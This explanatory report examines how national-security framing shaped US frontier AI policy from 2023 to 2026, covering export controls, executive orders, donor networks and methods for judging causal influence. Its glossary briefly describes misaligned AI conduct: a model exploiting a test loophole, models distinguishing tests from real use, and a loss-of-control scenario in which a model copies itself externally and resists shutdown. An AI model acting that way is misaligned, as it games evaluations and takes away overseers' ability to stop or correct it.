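# What National Security Framing Achieved for Frontier AI Safety Policy, 2023 to 2026

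## What the security framing was and why safety advocates used it

From 2023 on, a loose movement of researchers, policy organisations and donors tried to persuade governments, especially the US government, to act on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Many of them presented these dangers as national security problems involving weapons, espionage, cyberattacks and rivalry with China, which governments already have agencies, budgets and legal powers to address. Others in the movement thought this was a mistake and said so early. The framing remained in use after a change of president, and officials of both parties came to use it for ends that not all of its first users had wanted.

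### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2024 these included the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, the examples used in *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A foreign intelligence service that stole them could run the model on its own machines and train away its safeguards.

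*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) sorts the dangers of AI into misuse, malfunctions and "systemic" risks such as job losses. Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm, as when a criminal gang has one write its ransomware. Misalignment, a kind of malfunction, means that a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. A minor example is a model that exploits a loophole in a test instead of solving the task. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, for example because it has copied itself to outside computers and keeps running after its operators try to shut it down.

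Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control. That judgement may be out of date. By August 2026 the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), was citing numerous newly disclosed incidents of hacking by rogue models.

Pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's capabilities and safeguards before its public release. For instance, testers might ask a new model for help growing a dangerous virus and see how much help it gives. Bengio and colleagues warn that these test results do not reliably predict what happens in use, and that models have become better at telling tests from real use.

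In the glossary of the same report, an AI system is safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction, and secure if it resists interference such as a cyberattack or a leak of its code. National security, by contrast, means protecting a state. Politicians and advocates have switched between these meanings, sometimes on purpose.

### Three uses of one argument

National security framing means presenting the risks of AI as threats to the state, so that security institutions and powers seem the natural response. International relations scholars use a stricter concept, securitization, drawn from 1998 work by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* lists its usual elements as a perceived threat to survival, a sense of urgency and a readiness to bypass established norms. Securitization succeeds when the portrayal persuades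 people, whether or not the threat is real.

*Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024) uses a toy case to illustrate how a security label changes which responses look normal. Nobody expects a country to bomb a coal plant across the border whose smoke kills ten of its citizens a year, yet bombing the site of a missile launch that killed five seems possible. Most AI safety advocates wanted tests, reports and better-guarded computers, which are far less than emergency measures, but they too were counting on the label to have this effect.

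People drew three different conclusions from the framing.

Safety advocates used the security framing to argue for safety measures. In its July 2024 memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the Institute for Law & AI argued that models might soon help terrorists or hostile states acquire weapons of mass destruction or attack critical infrastructure. It concluded, "Wise regulation of frontier models is, therefore, a national security imperative."

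The security framing also served as a reason to outpace rivals. On 24 October 2024, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, presented a presidential memorandum on AI to officers and officials in Washington. He told them that "we have to be faster in deploying AI in our national security enterprise" than rivals are in theirs.

The security framing also served as a reason for the state to control models. On 15 May, Mahmood (2026) wrote in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that "these product releases are now national security events," which, if true, gives the government a claim to a say in them. Mahmood wrote the paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. Four weeks later, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The controls forced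 the models' removal from public access.

A single speech or document often used the framing for more than one of these purposes, and the purposes can conflict. A test that delays a release may make the public safer while setting the developer back against a competitor. Sullivan's answer was that safety standards let early trains run faster because people could trust the railways, and that trustworthy AI would likewise be adopted faster. The analogy works where mistrust keeps users away, but not where the safe course is to delay a model or not to build it, and those cases worried many safety advocates most.

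### Why advocates chose it

Advocates could expect politicians in both parties to listen to security arguments. In *No More Neutral Experts*, a strategy essay written after the February 2025 Paris AI summit, Leicht recalls that in 2023, when few politicians had views on AI, advocates talked to conservatives about national security and to liberals about reining in big technology companies. By this account, the security argument was at first aimed at Republicans. Democrats in office also adopted it, and Sullivan reported strong bipartisan signals from Congress in favour of funding the 2024 memorandum.

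The appeal of the security framing lasted into 2026. That May, Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden's, wrote a joint article in the New York Times. They asked for tighter chip export controls and mandatory safety audits of frontier models, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Ball Buchanan Bipartisan AI Security May 2026* (2026).

However, agreement that AI is a security matter is weak evidence of agreement about policy. Mahmood wanted independent government testing of frontier models and rejected "safetyism" in the same essay. Leicht doubted that security language alone would achieve much once politicians associated AI safety with Biden-era regulation. He thought advocates would fool nobody if they brought their old proposals back to Congress under a security label.

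The security framing also appealed to safety advocates for a more practical reason. Congress was slow to pass laws on frontier AI, and security law gave the president powers that needed no new statute. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) reported that Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, relied on the 73-year-old Defense Production Act. Section 705 of the act lets the president collect information from industry for the national defence. The order used the act to make developers of very large models report their training runs, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests.

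Export law looked just as promising. Under Commerce Department rules, software and data can be controlled items, and "export" can include posting non-public data on the internet or showing a controlled item to a foreigner inside the United States. This broad definition helps explain how an export rule could end up keeping a model from Americans.

The lawyers who mapped these powers acknowledged their limits. The Institute for Law & AI gave the short answer "no" to the question of whether existing law could support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models. Published open-source software mostly falls outside the export rules. Past surveys under section 705 had covered an industry at a single point in time, whereas the 2023 order required reports indefinitely. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush had called peacetime use of the section an intrusion. By March 2024, members of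 a House committee were divided over whether Biden's order was an illegal abuse of power (The Washington Times, 2024).

Advocates seem to have given less weight to another risk, which was that the next president would inherit any powers that need no vote in Congress and could drop them or use them for other purposes. President Trump rescinded the 2023 order on his first day in office. In the summer of 2026, his administration was overseeing frontier models through existing authorities and informal requests, according to the law firm HSF Kramer in *License to Model* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, had itself suggested using the Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers for AI policy in *The White House Chapter* (June 2024). Two years later, it accepted that a president might have to restrict a dangerous model, and called for disclosure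 rules and access to the courts as checks on how Trump did so.

Finally, the framing matched dangers that officials already knew. Federal guidance on the Defense Production Act named terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters as grounds for using its powers over contracts and supplies, and the literature on AI risk discussed all four. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compared AI with nuclear weapons and warned that AI "hackers and virologists" would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Counterintelligence officers could see why a foreign intelligence service would want to steal model weights without needing a theory of machine intentions. Sullivan's memorandum made threats to the AI sector a top-tier intelligence priority.

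The security framing reflected a practical concern. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

### What critics objected to

Some critics expected the framing to narrow the agenda. Security agencies are built to deal with enemies, and a misaligned model has no enemy behind it. Job losses have even less to do with their work. Deogin argued that treating AI as a national defence matter would also rule out remedies such as a moratorium or a single international project, and would leave little room for open questioning. Leicht instead asked advocates which of their 2023 proposals they were willing to give up.

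Later events partly support this. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service noted an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as building human values into models, towards protecting AI from outside threats (*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But the administration had also changed, so the framing may not be the cause. Security documents also continued to address control. According to the same service, a June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security requires that the systems agencies adopt be "steerable, and controllable". One reader who replied to Leicht defended the change of language, arguing that safety is about the harm we might do to others, security is about the harm others might do to us, and only the second concern moves states to act.

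Some people in the safety field also feared a race. In *Careless talk on US-China AI competition*, a safety researcher objected to how the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, wrote about China in its newsletter. The researcher otherwise admired the newsletter, but wrote that us-against-them talk destroys people's ability to think sensibly.

Deogin supported this worry with work by the scholar Nathan Sears, who had compared ten cases of possible threats to humanity, from atomic energy to the loss of biodiversity. Sears found that joint action tended to fail when great powers saw the issue as a contest between nations. Deogin saw the same framing in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which mentions national security 31 times and humanity 6 times. Deogin argued that once a state believes its survival depends on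 supremacy in AI, it will race even if it has no real competitor.

Deogin's list of ten cases is too short to prove a rule, and two of its partial successes, nuclear non-proliferation and the effort against biological weapons, also served the great powers' own security. Security language can also express restraint, as when Hendrycks and colleagues used it to warn of war between great powers. The critics have stronger evidence in how others used the argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects what large AI companies told the Trump administration when it asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Amazon wrote that open markets and technological dynamism best served national security. The article contends that when survival is at stake, a choice among reasonable policies becomes a yes-or-no question, and regulation loses. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025)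 adds that arms-race talk weakens long-standing military standards for acceptable risk, which can set precedents for civilian systems.

*AI race*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, noted that rival teams might hide information about their models, which would make it harder for them to trust one another. The US government also kept parts of its AI policy secret. In June 2024, a White House official announced that part of the coming memorandum on AI would be classified. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 calls for a classified process to decide which models count as dangerous in cyber operations, and in August the administration reportedly completed its framework for reviewing such models and declined to publish it.

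Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, since publishing a test of hacking ability could teach people to hack. That defence does not apply to the rules on who gets a new model first. The Center for American Progress pointed out that an administration could use hidden rules to give its own party's national committee early access before an election and refuse the other party's, and nobody outside would know.

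### Timeline, October 2023 to November 2026

- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- **January 2024:** The Commerce Department begins to require safety test results from developers.
- **May 2024:** US and Chinese officials meet in Geneva to discuss the risks of AI.
- **24 October 2024:** The Biden administration issues its National Security Memorandum on AI.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
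- **February 2025:** Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
- **June 2025:** The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities.
- **2 June 2026:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity.
- **12 June 2026:** The Commerce Department places export controls on Mythos and Fable.
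- **3 November 2026:** Democrats win control of Congress, reports Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*.

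## How to tell whether a framing changed a policy

From 2023 on, officials often described AI as a national security matter and then took action on AI, but that sequence does not show that the security argument persuaded them. They might have taken the same steps if advocates had talked about consumer protection instead, or had never met with them.

### The counterfactual effect

The counterfactual effect of a cause is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that cause. Nobody can rerun history, so it is best put in terms of probability:

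Counterfactual effect = P(policy with the framing) − P(policy without the framing)

A result of 0.5 means the framing raised the chance of the policy by 50 percentage points. A negative result means the framing made the policy less likely.

A security framing has a small effect when other causes would have been enough to produce the policy. In an example with invented numbers, a plan already inside a ministry has a 0.5 chance of producing a certain policy by itself, pressure from companies has a 0.6 chance, and the security framing has a 0.4 chance. If the three are independent, the probability that all of them fail is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the policy has a 0.88 chance. Without the framing, the probability that the other two fail is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so the policy still has a 0.80 chance. The framing therefore added only 0.08, although it had a 0.4 chance of producing the policy alone.

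This helps explain why advocates can be sincere and still claim too much. Out of 100 worlds that follow these invented numbers, 88 get the policy. The security argument was strong enough to bring it about alone in 40 of them, but the policy depended on it in only 8. In the other 32, an advocate could truthfully report that the argument had convinced officials, even though the policy would have come anyway. The separate effects of the three causes also can't be treated as shares of the credit, because they are 0.12, 0.18 and 0.08, which add up to 0.38, far less than 0.88.

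Stephan, a psychologist at the University of Göttingen, studies how people decide what caused a single event. Even a strong cause may have played no part in a particular case, because another cause produced the effect first. His model therefore accounts for when each cause began and how long it usually takes to work, and it predicted the pattern of people's judgements in four experiments. For policy, drafting dates matter a great deal, because even a persuasive briefing cannot explain a rule that officials had settled a month earlier.

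The assumption that causes are independent is often wrong. If the security argument tends to succeed in the same places where companies and ministries already want the policy, its effect is even smaller than 0.08. But the effect can also be larger, because one cause may work only when another is present. Suppose a cyberattack has a 0.5 chance of happening and leads to a new law only if officials already have a security argument for one. Removing the argument then lowers the chance of a law by the full 0.5.

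"Without the framing" also needs a definition. If advocates had not talked about weapons and China, they would probably have made other arguments, perhaps about fraud, children or the power of large technology companies, and some of those might have worked. The outcome needs a definition too, because a framing may have no effect on whether a government sets up a testing body but a large effect on what that body tests.

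### Traces in the record

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the framing, so they look for traces that its influence would have left. Political scientists call this process tracing. They test a causal claim about a particular case against records such as drafts, dates, minutes and letters, and against participants' memories. They usually distinguish four tests by how much passing or failing each one would prove. The examples in this table concern the claim that the security argument brought about an imaginary rule requiring AI companies to report dangerous capabilities.

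| Test | Example | If the claim passes | If the claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The minister mentions national security in a speech about the rule. | It becomes slightly more plausible. | It becomes slightly less plausible. |
| Hoop | Officials had heard the security argument before they settled on the rule. | It stays in contention. | It is out. |
| Smoking gun | A private note records that a briefing on bioweapons made the minister drop her objections. | It has strong support. | It is somewhat weaker but survives. |
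| Doubly decisive | Complete and candid minutes show that the security argument, and no other, turned the cabinet in favour. | It holds, and its rivals are out. | It is out. |

BetterEvaluation, an online resource for evaluators, notes that doubly decisive evidence is rarely available. Hoop tests are useful because dates are often public even when motives are not. But passing one, for example by showing that advocates met the right officials in time, shows only that influence was possible.

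Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, regard the four labels as unnecessary. Evidence supports a claim to a greater or lesser degree, they argue, and a single rule governs all of it. This is Bayes' rule, which in its odds form reads:

Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if a rival claim is true. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher starts with a probability of 0.30 that the framing changed a policy. The odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. The minister then cites national security in public. She would probably do this if the argument had persuaded her, but she might well do it anyway, since the phrase sounds serious and few people want to oppose it. A ratio of 1.5 seems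 fair. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 gives 0.64, or a probability of about 0.39. If the researcher instead finds a private document that is ten times as likely to exist if the framing changed the policy as if it didn't, the odds rise to 4.3 and the probability to about 0.81.

Repeated statements are weaker evidence than they seem when they share a source. Three independent public statements, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the researcher's probability from 0.30 to about 0.59. Three speeches written from the same talking points are close to a single piece of evidence, and would raise it only to about 0.39. Fairfield and Charman make the general point that researchers must judge each new item in light of the evidence they have already counted.

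The result also depends on the starting probability. With the same private document, a sceptic who began at 0.10 ends at 0.53, and a believer who began at 0.50 ends at 0.91. Fairfield and Charman suggest giving each rival an equal starting probability, trying several starting points, or publishing only the likelihood ratios and letting readers supply the rest. They also admit that such numbers are partly arbitrary in qualitative research. The exercise is useful for showing where two people disagree. For example, one may think that a minister would have cited national security whatever her reasons, while the other thinks the words were unusual for her.

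### Public reasons and private ones

*Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas* (Jacobs 2013) explains why public justifications are poor evidence. Politicians want broad support, so they hide selfish motives and stress the benefits to everyone. Taking their speeches at face value therefore means crediting respectable ideas too often. Jacobs asks for evidence that the decision-makers held the idea, that they applied it to the choice in question, and that it was not just a reflection of their circumstances. The last is difficult to show because ideas and interests often favor the same policy. For example, voters who want a hard line on China tend to elect politicians who sincerely believe in one and who would also lose votes by softening it.

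Jacobs generally prefers records of closed meetings, where officials have less reason to perform. Yuen Foong Khong's study of the Vietnam War used minutes and correspondence to show that American officials repeatedly drew analogies to the appeasement of Hitler and the Korean War. Omissions can also be evidence. When German officials designed the world's first public pension scheme in 1889, they never discussed the risk that a later government might raid the fund, as one did within 30 years. Jacobs takes this as a sign that they thought of pensions as a kind of private insurance. The omission is informative because the transcripts were fairly complete and some participants would have gained by raising the risk. The same inference would be unsafe for much of recent AI policy, where part of the record is classified.

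O'Mahoney (2015), in *Why did they do that?*, rejects the preference for private documents as evidence of motive, because people have reasons to mislead colleagues and spouses as well as the public. For example, an official writing an internal memo may hide idealistic motives behind a cold analysis of the national interest in order to look competent. An official whose real worry was losing control of AI systems might likewise write a memo about China. O'Mahoney also cites a comparison of President Kennedy's speeches with his secretly recorded conversations, which found his public and private beliefs strikingly similar. On this view, the best explanation is the one that fits what people told different audiences, what they did and what they stood to gain.

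This objection is good, and it makes some private documents weaker evidence. A memo that merely mentions national security may warrant a ratio not much above 1.5. A ratio of ten requires evidence that would be rare if a rival explanation were true, such as a record of an official changing position after a briefing.

O'Mahoney also distinguishes officials' reasons for wanting a policy from the reasons that enable them to enact it. A minister may want a rule for private motives and get it through because nobody dares to dispute the security case for it. The rule would not have passed without the framing, even though the framing persuaded no one in the ministry. Public statements and opponents' responses to them are the better evidence of this kind of influence.

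### Rival explanations

A likelihood ratio depends on the rival explanation. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a suspect's glove found at a murder scene. The glove is damaging if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much less so if the other suspect is the owner's bitter former spouse, who could have taken the glove and planted it. They also warn against testing a favourite explanation against "everything else". Another scholar had said that deterrence, a lack of military usefulness, and a moral taboo were about equally plausible at first sight as explanations for why the United States did not use nuclear weapons after 1945. He then gave the taboo a starting probability of 40 percent and the other two 60 percent between them, when equal treatment would have meant a third each.

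For AI policy, four rivals to the security framing come up over and over.

Officials may have been carrying out an agenda that was already under way, as with US export controls on chips, which began before 2023. Earlier drafts, budgets and speeches can show this. If a measure closely follows a plan that predates the advocacy, advocates can claim at most to have sped it up or changed its details.

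A policy may have changed because of a sudden event rather than a framing. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and President Trump signed his order on AI and cybersecurity in June. A model that can break into computers would alarm a government even if AI safety advocates had never spoken to it. But a shock seldom determines which policy a government chooses, so researchers should check whether officials took up proposals that advocates had already written or came up with their own.

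Companies may have wanted the measure, or may have wanted a weak version in place of a strong one, and it is hard to tell which from their public support. O'Mahoney describes research on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. An earlier scholar had concluded from a letter that business groups favoured a version of the scheme, but statements from before the Democrats' landslide in the 1964 election showed that they had opposed it outright and had offered an alternative only to dilute a bill they expected to face. An AI company that welcomes government testing may likewise only prefer it to stricter regulation.

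Officials may also use security language because the law behind a measure requires it. Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, and a president who uses a defence statute has to talk about defence. The public statement therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and provides almost no evidence either way. Measures that needed no security law are a better test, because officials who cited national security for them chose to do so.

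Several of these explanations can be true together. Fairfield and Charman therefore treat each mixture as a separate hypothesis, such as "mostly the shock, with some help from the framing" or "both in roughly equal measure". Jacobs adds that if officials keep to a policy after their material incentives have changed, they more likely believed in it. In the postwar decades, for example, Congress and successive presidents kept cutting tariffs while the US trade position worsened and industries lobbied for protection. The change of president in January 2025 allows a rougher version of this test, because it changed the officials as well as their incentives.

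### Claims of credit

Much of the evidence about influence comes from people with a stake in the answer. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, in a 2011 article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, write that advocates have "profound incentives to overstate their own importance". They compare two American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for a cap on carbon emissions. Both had years of preparation, ample money and wide coalitions. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the carbon cap never reached the Senate floor, and Teles and Schmitt suggest that the difference may have been mainly luck.

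Lyons, McKay and Reifler (2020) studied overconfidence among US lobbyists by comparing how they rated their own success, taking into account what happened to the legislation. The lobbyists rated their success higher than objective data would support, according to *The challenges with measuring the impact of lobbying*, a review on the EA Forum.

Donors are biased judges too. A foundation that has spent millions on a campaign would like to hear that it worked, and its staff have grants to defend. Teles and Schmitt write that funders have taught advocates to present plans with interim goals, although politics rarely follows such plans. Meetings held and reports sent are easy to count, but they measure effort rather than influence.

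Officials also have reasons to understate the influence of advocates. A minister who admits that a lobby group changed her mind may look weak or captured, so a denial isn't strong evidence either. To work around this reticence, a survey reported in *Studying honest answers to sensitive issues in politics* used a randomised response technique to ask German parliamentarians how open they were to accepting advantages from interest groups in return for favourable votes. Chance partly determines each answer, so researchers can estimate how common a behaviour is without learning what any one member did. Some advocates also prefer to keep their influence quiet, especially if publicity would embarrass the officials who listened to them.

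Dür (2008), writing about interest groups in the European Union, says researchers can measure influence by tracing the process, asking people who they think had influence, or comparing the outcome with what each group wanted. All three methods have faults. The third, for example, credits a group with influence even if it asked for something the government was about to do anyway. Dür recommends combining the methods and thinks people exaggerate the difficulty of measuring influence. Teles and Schmitt are less hopeful. They consider evaluation a craft closer to intelligence analysis than to science, and think it is almost impossible to judge a single project. They would judge organisations over many years instead.

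Their long view also covers whether a policy lasts after it passes. Airline deregulation lasted, while the US tax reform of 1986, a famous bipartisan success, was gradually undone. An advocate who helped pass a rule that the next government repealed did change policy, but for less time than expected when the rule was announced.

### Losses

Critics who blame the security framing for a loss are also making a causal claim, which needs the same test. Security and race language may have contributed to President Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order, but a new president may want to undo his predecessor's orders whatever their wording. If, again using invented numbers, the order had a 0.90 chance of repeal without that language and a 0.95 chance with it, the language raised the chance by 0.05. The four rival explanations also apply here, since an existing deregulatory agenda, a competitor's new model,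 company lobbying and the ease of revoking an executive order could each explain a retreat from safety rules.

A framing can have a large effect even when the campaign that used it fails. If it raised a law's chance of passing from 0.1 to 0.4, the law would still fail more often than not. Critics also have a stake in how the framing is judged, since many of them predicted that it would cause harm.

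The framing can do damage even where it first succeeds. Teles and Schmitt note that early wins may mobilise opponents and that modest laws may let politicians feel they have dealt with a problem. To blame the framing for such a backlash, a critic would need evidence that opponents were reacting to the security argument and would have opposed the same rule less strongly if it had been justified on other grounds.

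## How the security argument reached officials

Much of the security argument reached Washington through people funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy. From 2019 on, it paid for a think tank, research at the RAND Corporation and fellowships that placed technical experts in government. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

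### A think tank for security and technology

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy granted Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. His first team included a CIA analyst of Chinese technology and a former Pentagon official who had planned cyber policy.

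Open Philanthropy explained the grant in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, where it complained that security officials were often too focused on technological superiority. It took this view from *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig. A country can be far ahead and still suffer accidents, and the foundation thought that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make accidents and arms races much more likely. It hoped that well-advised officials would take those dangers seriously, but feared that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and bring on harmful regulation.

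Critics later accused the same network of encouraging the fixation that the grant was meant to correct. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) argued that think tanks tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had used their access to the Biden White House to cast AI as a new arms race. Both accounts may be right, because a donor can choose a think tank's director and subject but has much less say over how officials who already see China as a rival use its reports.

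The foundation kept giving, and after Matheny moved to RAND it gave there too. Open Philanthropy left the RAND gifts to his discretion.

| Date | Recipient | Sum | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million | Launch, over five years |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.9 million | General support, over three years |
| 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Policy training and a research fund |
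| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| After July 2024 | RAND | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million | Training, research and a China centre, among other uses |

The three CSET grants total about $102 million. With this money and funding from smaller donors, CSET grew to more than 50 full-time staff and published more than 120 reports. In 2019, Open Philanthropy warned that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the White House in March 2021, and Open Philanthropy made the $38.9 million grant five months later.

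### From CSET to the White House and RAND

Matheny held three technology and national security posts in the Biden White House, according to ARLIS, a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland. He had also served on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. In July 2022 he became head of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that has advised the US government for decades.

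While in the White House, Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan from Georgetown's CSET to help shape AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reconstructed the appointment from government records. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month.

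The Washington Examiner was concerned about a conflict of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, and Buchanan later helped design chip export controls of a kind that Anthropic supports. Moskovitz moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity in 2025. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." The newspaper conceded that ties to CSET do not show that donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often back people who already agree with them.

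Open Philanthropy was not the only donor with connections in the administration. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salary of an official who became chief of staff at the White House science office. Without CSET, the administration might well have filled its technology posts from another security-minded institution, which makes the network's counterfactual effect smaller than its list of appointments suggests.

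### Fellows in Congress

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with a background in AI or biotechnology and helps them find one- or two-year placements in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million to start, and Good Ventures, another of the couple's foundations, gave $11.8 million in 2023. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported these sums and counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Open Philanthropy also ran its own fellowship, with 15 people in its first class.

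The fellows first drew wide attention in October 2023, when Politico reported on them. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three closest allies of Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a fellow paid for by Open Philanthropy. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing AI developers, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics in Politico's report feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would bind companies sooner. Their complaint was about the fellows' priorities, and we can't tell from it whether the fellows argued in terms of national security.

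The evidence on that point is better for export controls. Horizon's profiles describe one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee as "supporting export controls". They describe another, at the Commerce Department bureau that writes the controls, as studying whether they could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped write it.

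Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows span the political spectrum and that host offices direct their work. A person close to the institute added that some fellows are skeptical of export controls or effective altruism. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still considered it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funders have an interest.

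Horizon's supporters make a narrower claim than its critics do. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, reported that every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. That is a good result for a training scheme, but it doesn't show whether any bill changed, and senators who ask for an AI specialist have usually already decided to work on AI.

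### RAND and Executive Order 14110

The case for influence is strongest for Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND researchers had helped write it. In September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, demanding details. Cruz cited Politico's account that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4, which contained the reporting requirements for AI developers. He added that the order included all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made at a Senate subcommittee hearing on threats to national security on 19 September 2023.

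The match is weaker evidence of the testimony's influence than it appears. Alstott testified six weeks before Biden signed the order. If RAND was already helping with the text by then, his recommendations and the order may have had the same source. If RAND was not yet involved, the testimony had little time to reshape a long order that the White House was already preparing. The drafts matter more because they could have shaped the order's details.

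Cruz was also a hostile source. In the same letter, he accused RAND of helping the administration censor Americans and described Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* had reported nine months earlier that Matheny's term would end on 31 December 2023.

After Politico's report, a RAND spokesperson said it had contributed initial recommendations for some provisions. A spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order. Sella Nevo, who directed a RAND centre and had co-written a report on protecting model weights, told VentureBeat that his centre had no direct part in the order and had not known about it. He pointed out that the order's terms on weight security repeated voluntary commitments that the White House had announced months before his report.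 He also found the coverage conspiratorial, since advising policymakers is what RAND does.

Matheny had sounded prouder at an internal meeting in October 2023, where, according to the Washington Examiner, he said RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an executive action expected the following week. As chief executive, he had reason to overstate RAND's importance to his own staff, while a spokesperson under political attack had reason to play it down. Since both describe RAND as contributing, it very probably did. The evidence that the order would not have existed without RAND is much weaker, because the White House had already obtained the companies' voluntary commitments.

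The grants add little to this. The larger 2023 gift, of $10.5 million, came in October 2023, the month Biden signed the order, so it can hardly have paid for much of the drafting. A change of mind after contact is stronger evidence of influence than funding or access, which show only that influence was possible. For instance, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump backed away from signing an AI order in May 2026 after lobbying in which David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played key roles. Their influence did not depend on a fellowship programme.

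### Two strategies for a wider audience

Some advocates made their case publicly. In *Situational Awareness*, released in June 2024, Aschenbrenner argued that if trends in computing power and algorithms continued, AI systems could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Companies would then use huge numbers of these systems for AI research, compressing years of progress into months. The first state to reach that point would gain a decisive military advantage. He thought AI companies guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal the results, and he expected the US government to take over the work in a project like the one that built the atomic bomb.

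Aschenbrenner reasoned that safety depends on the size of a country's lead. A country that is two years ahead can take six months to make its systems reliable, while one that is two months ahead can't. The weak point of this argument is that rivals respond. If an American sprint makes China sprint too, the lead may never grow large enough to allow such a delay. Deogin raised a similar objection.

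In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work) through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The timing fits with Aschenbrenner having influenced the recommendation, but the commission could also have reached it without him, because it exists to study China as a competitor and people had been comparing AI to the atomic bomb for years.

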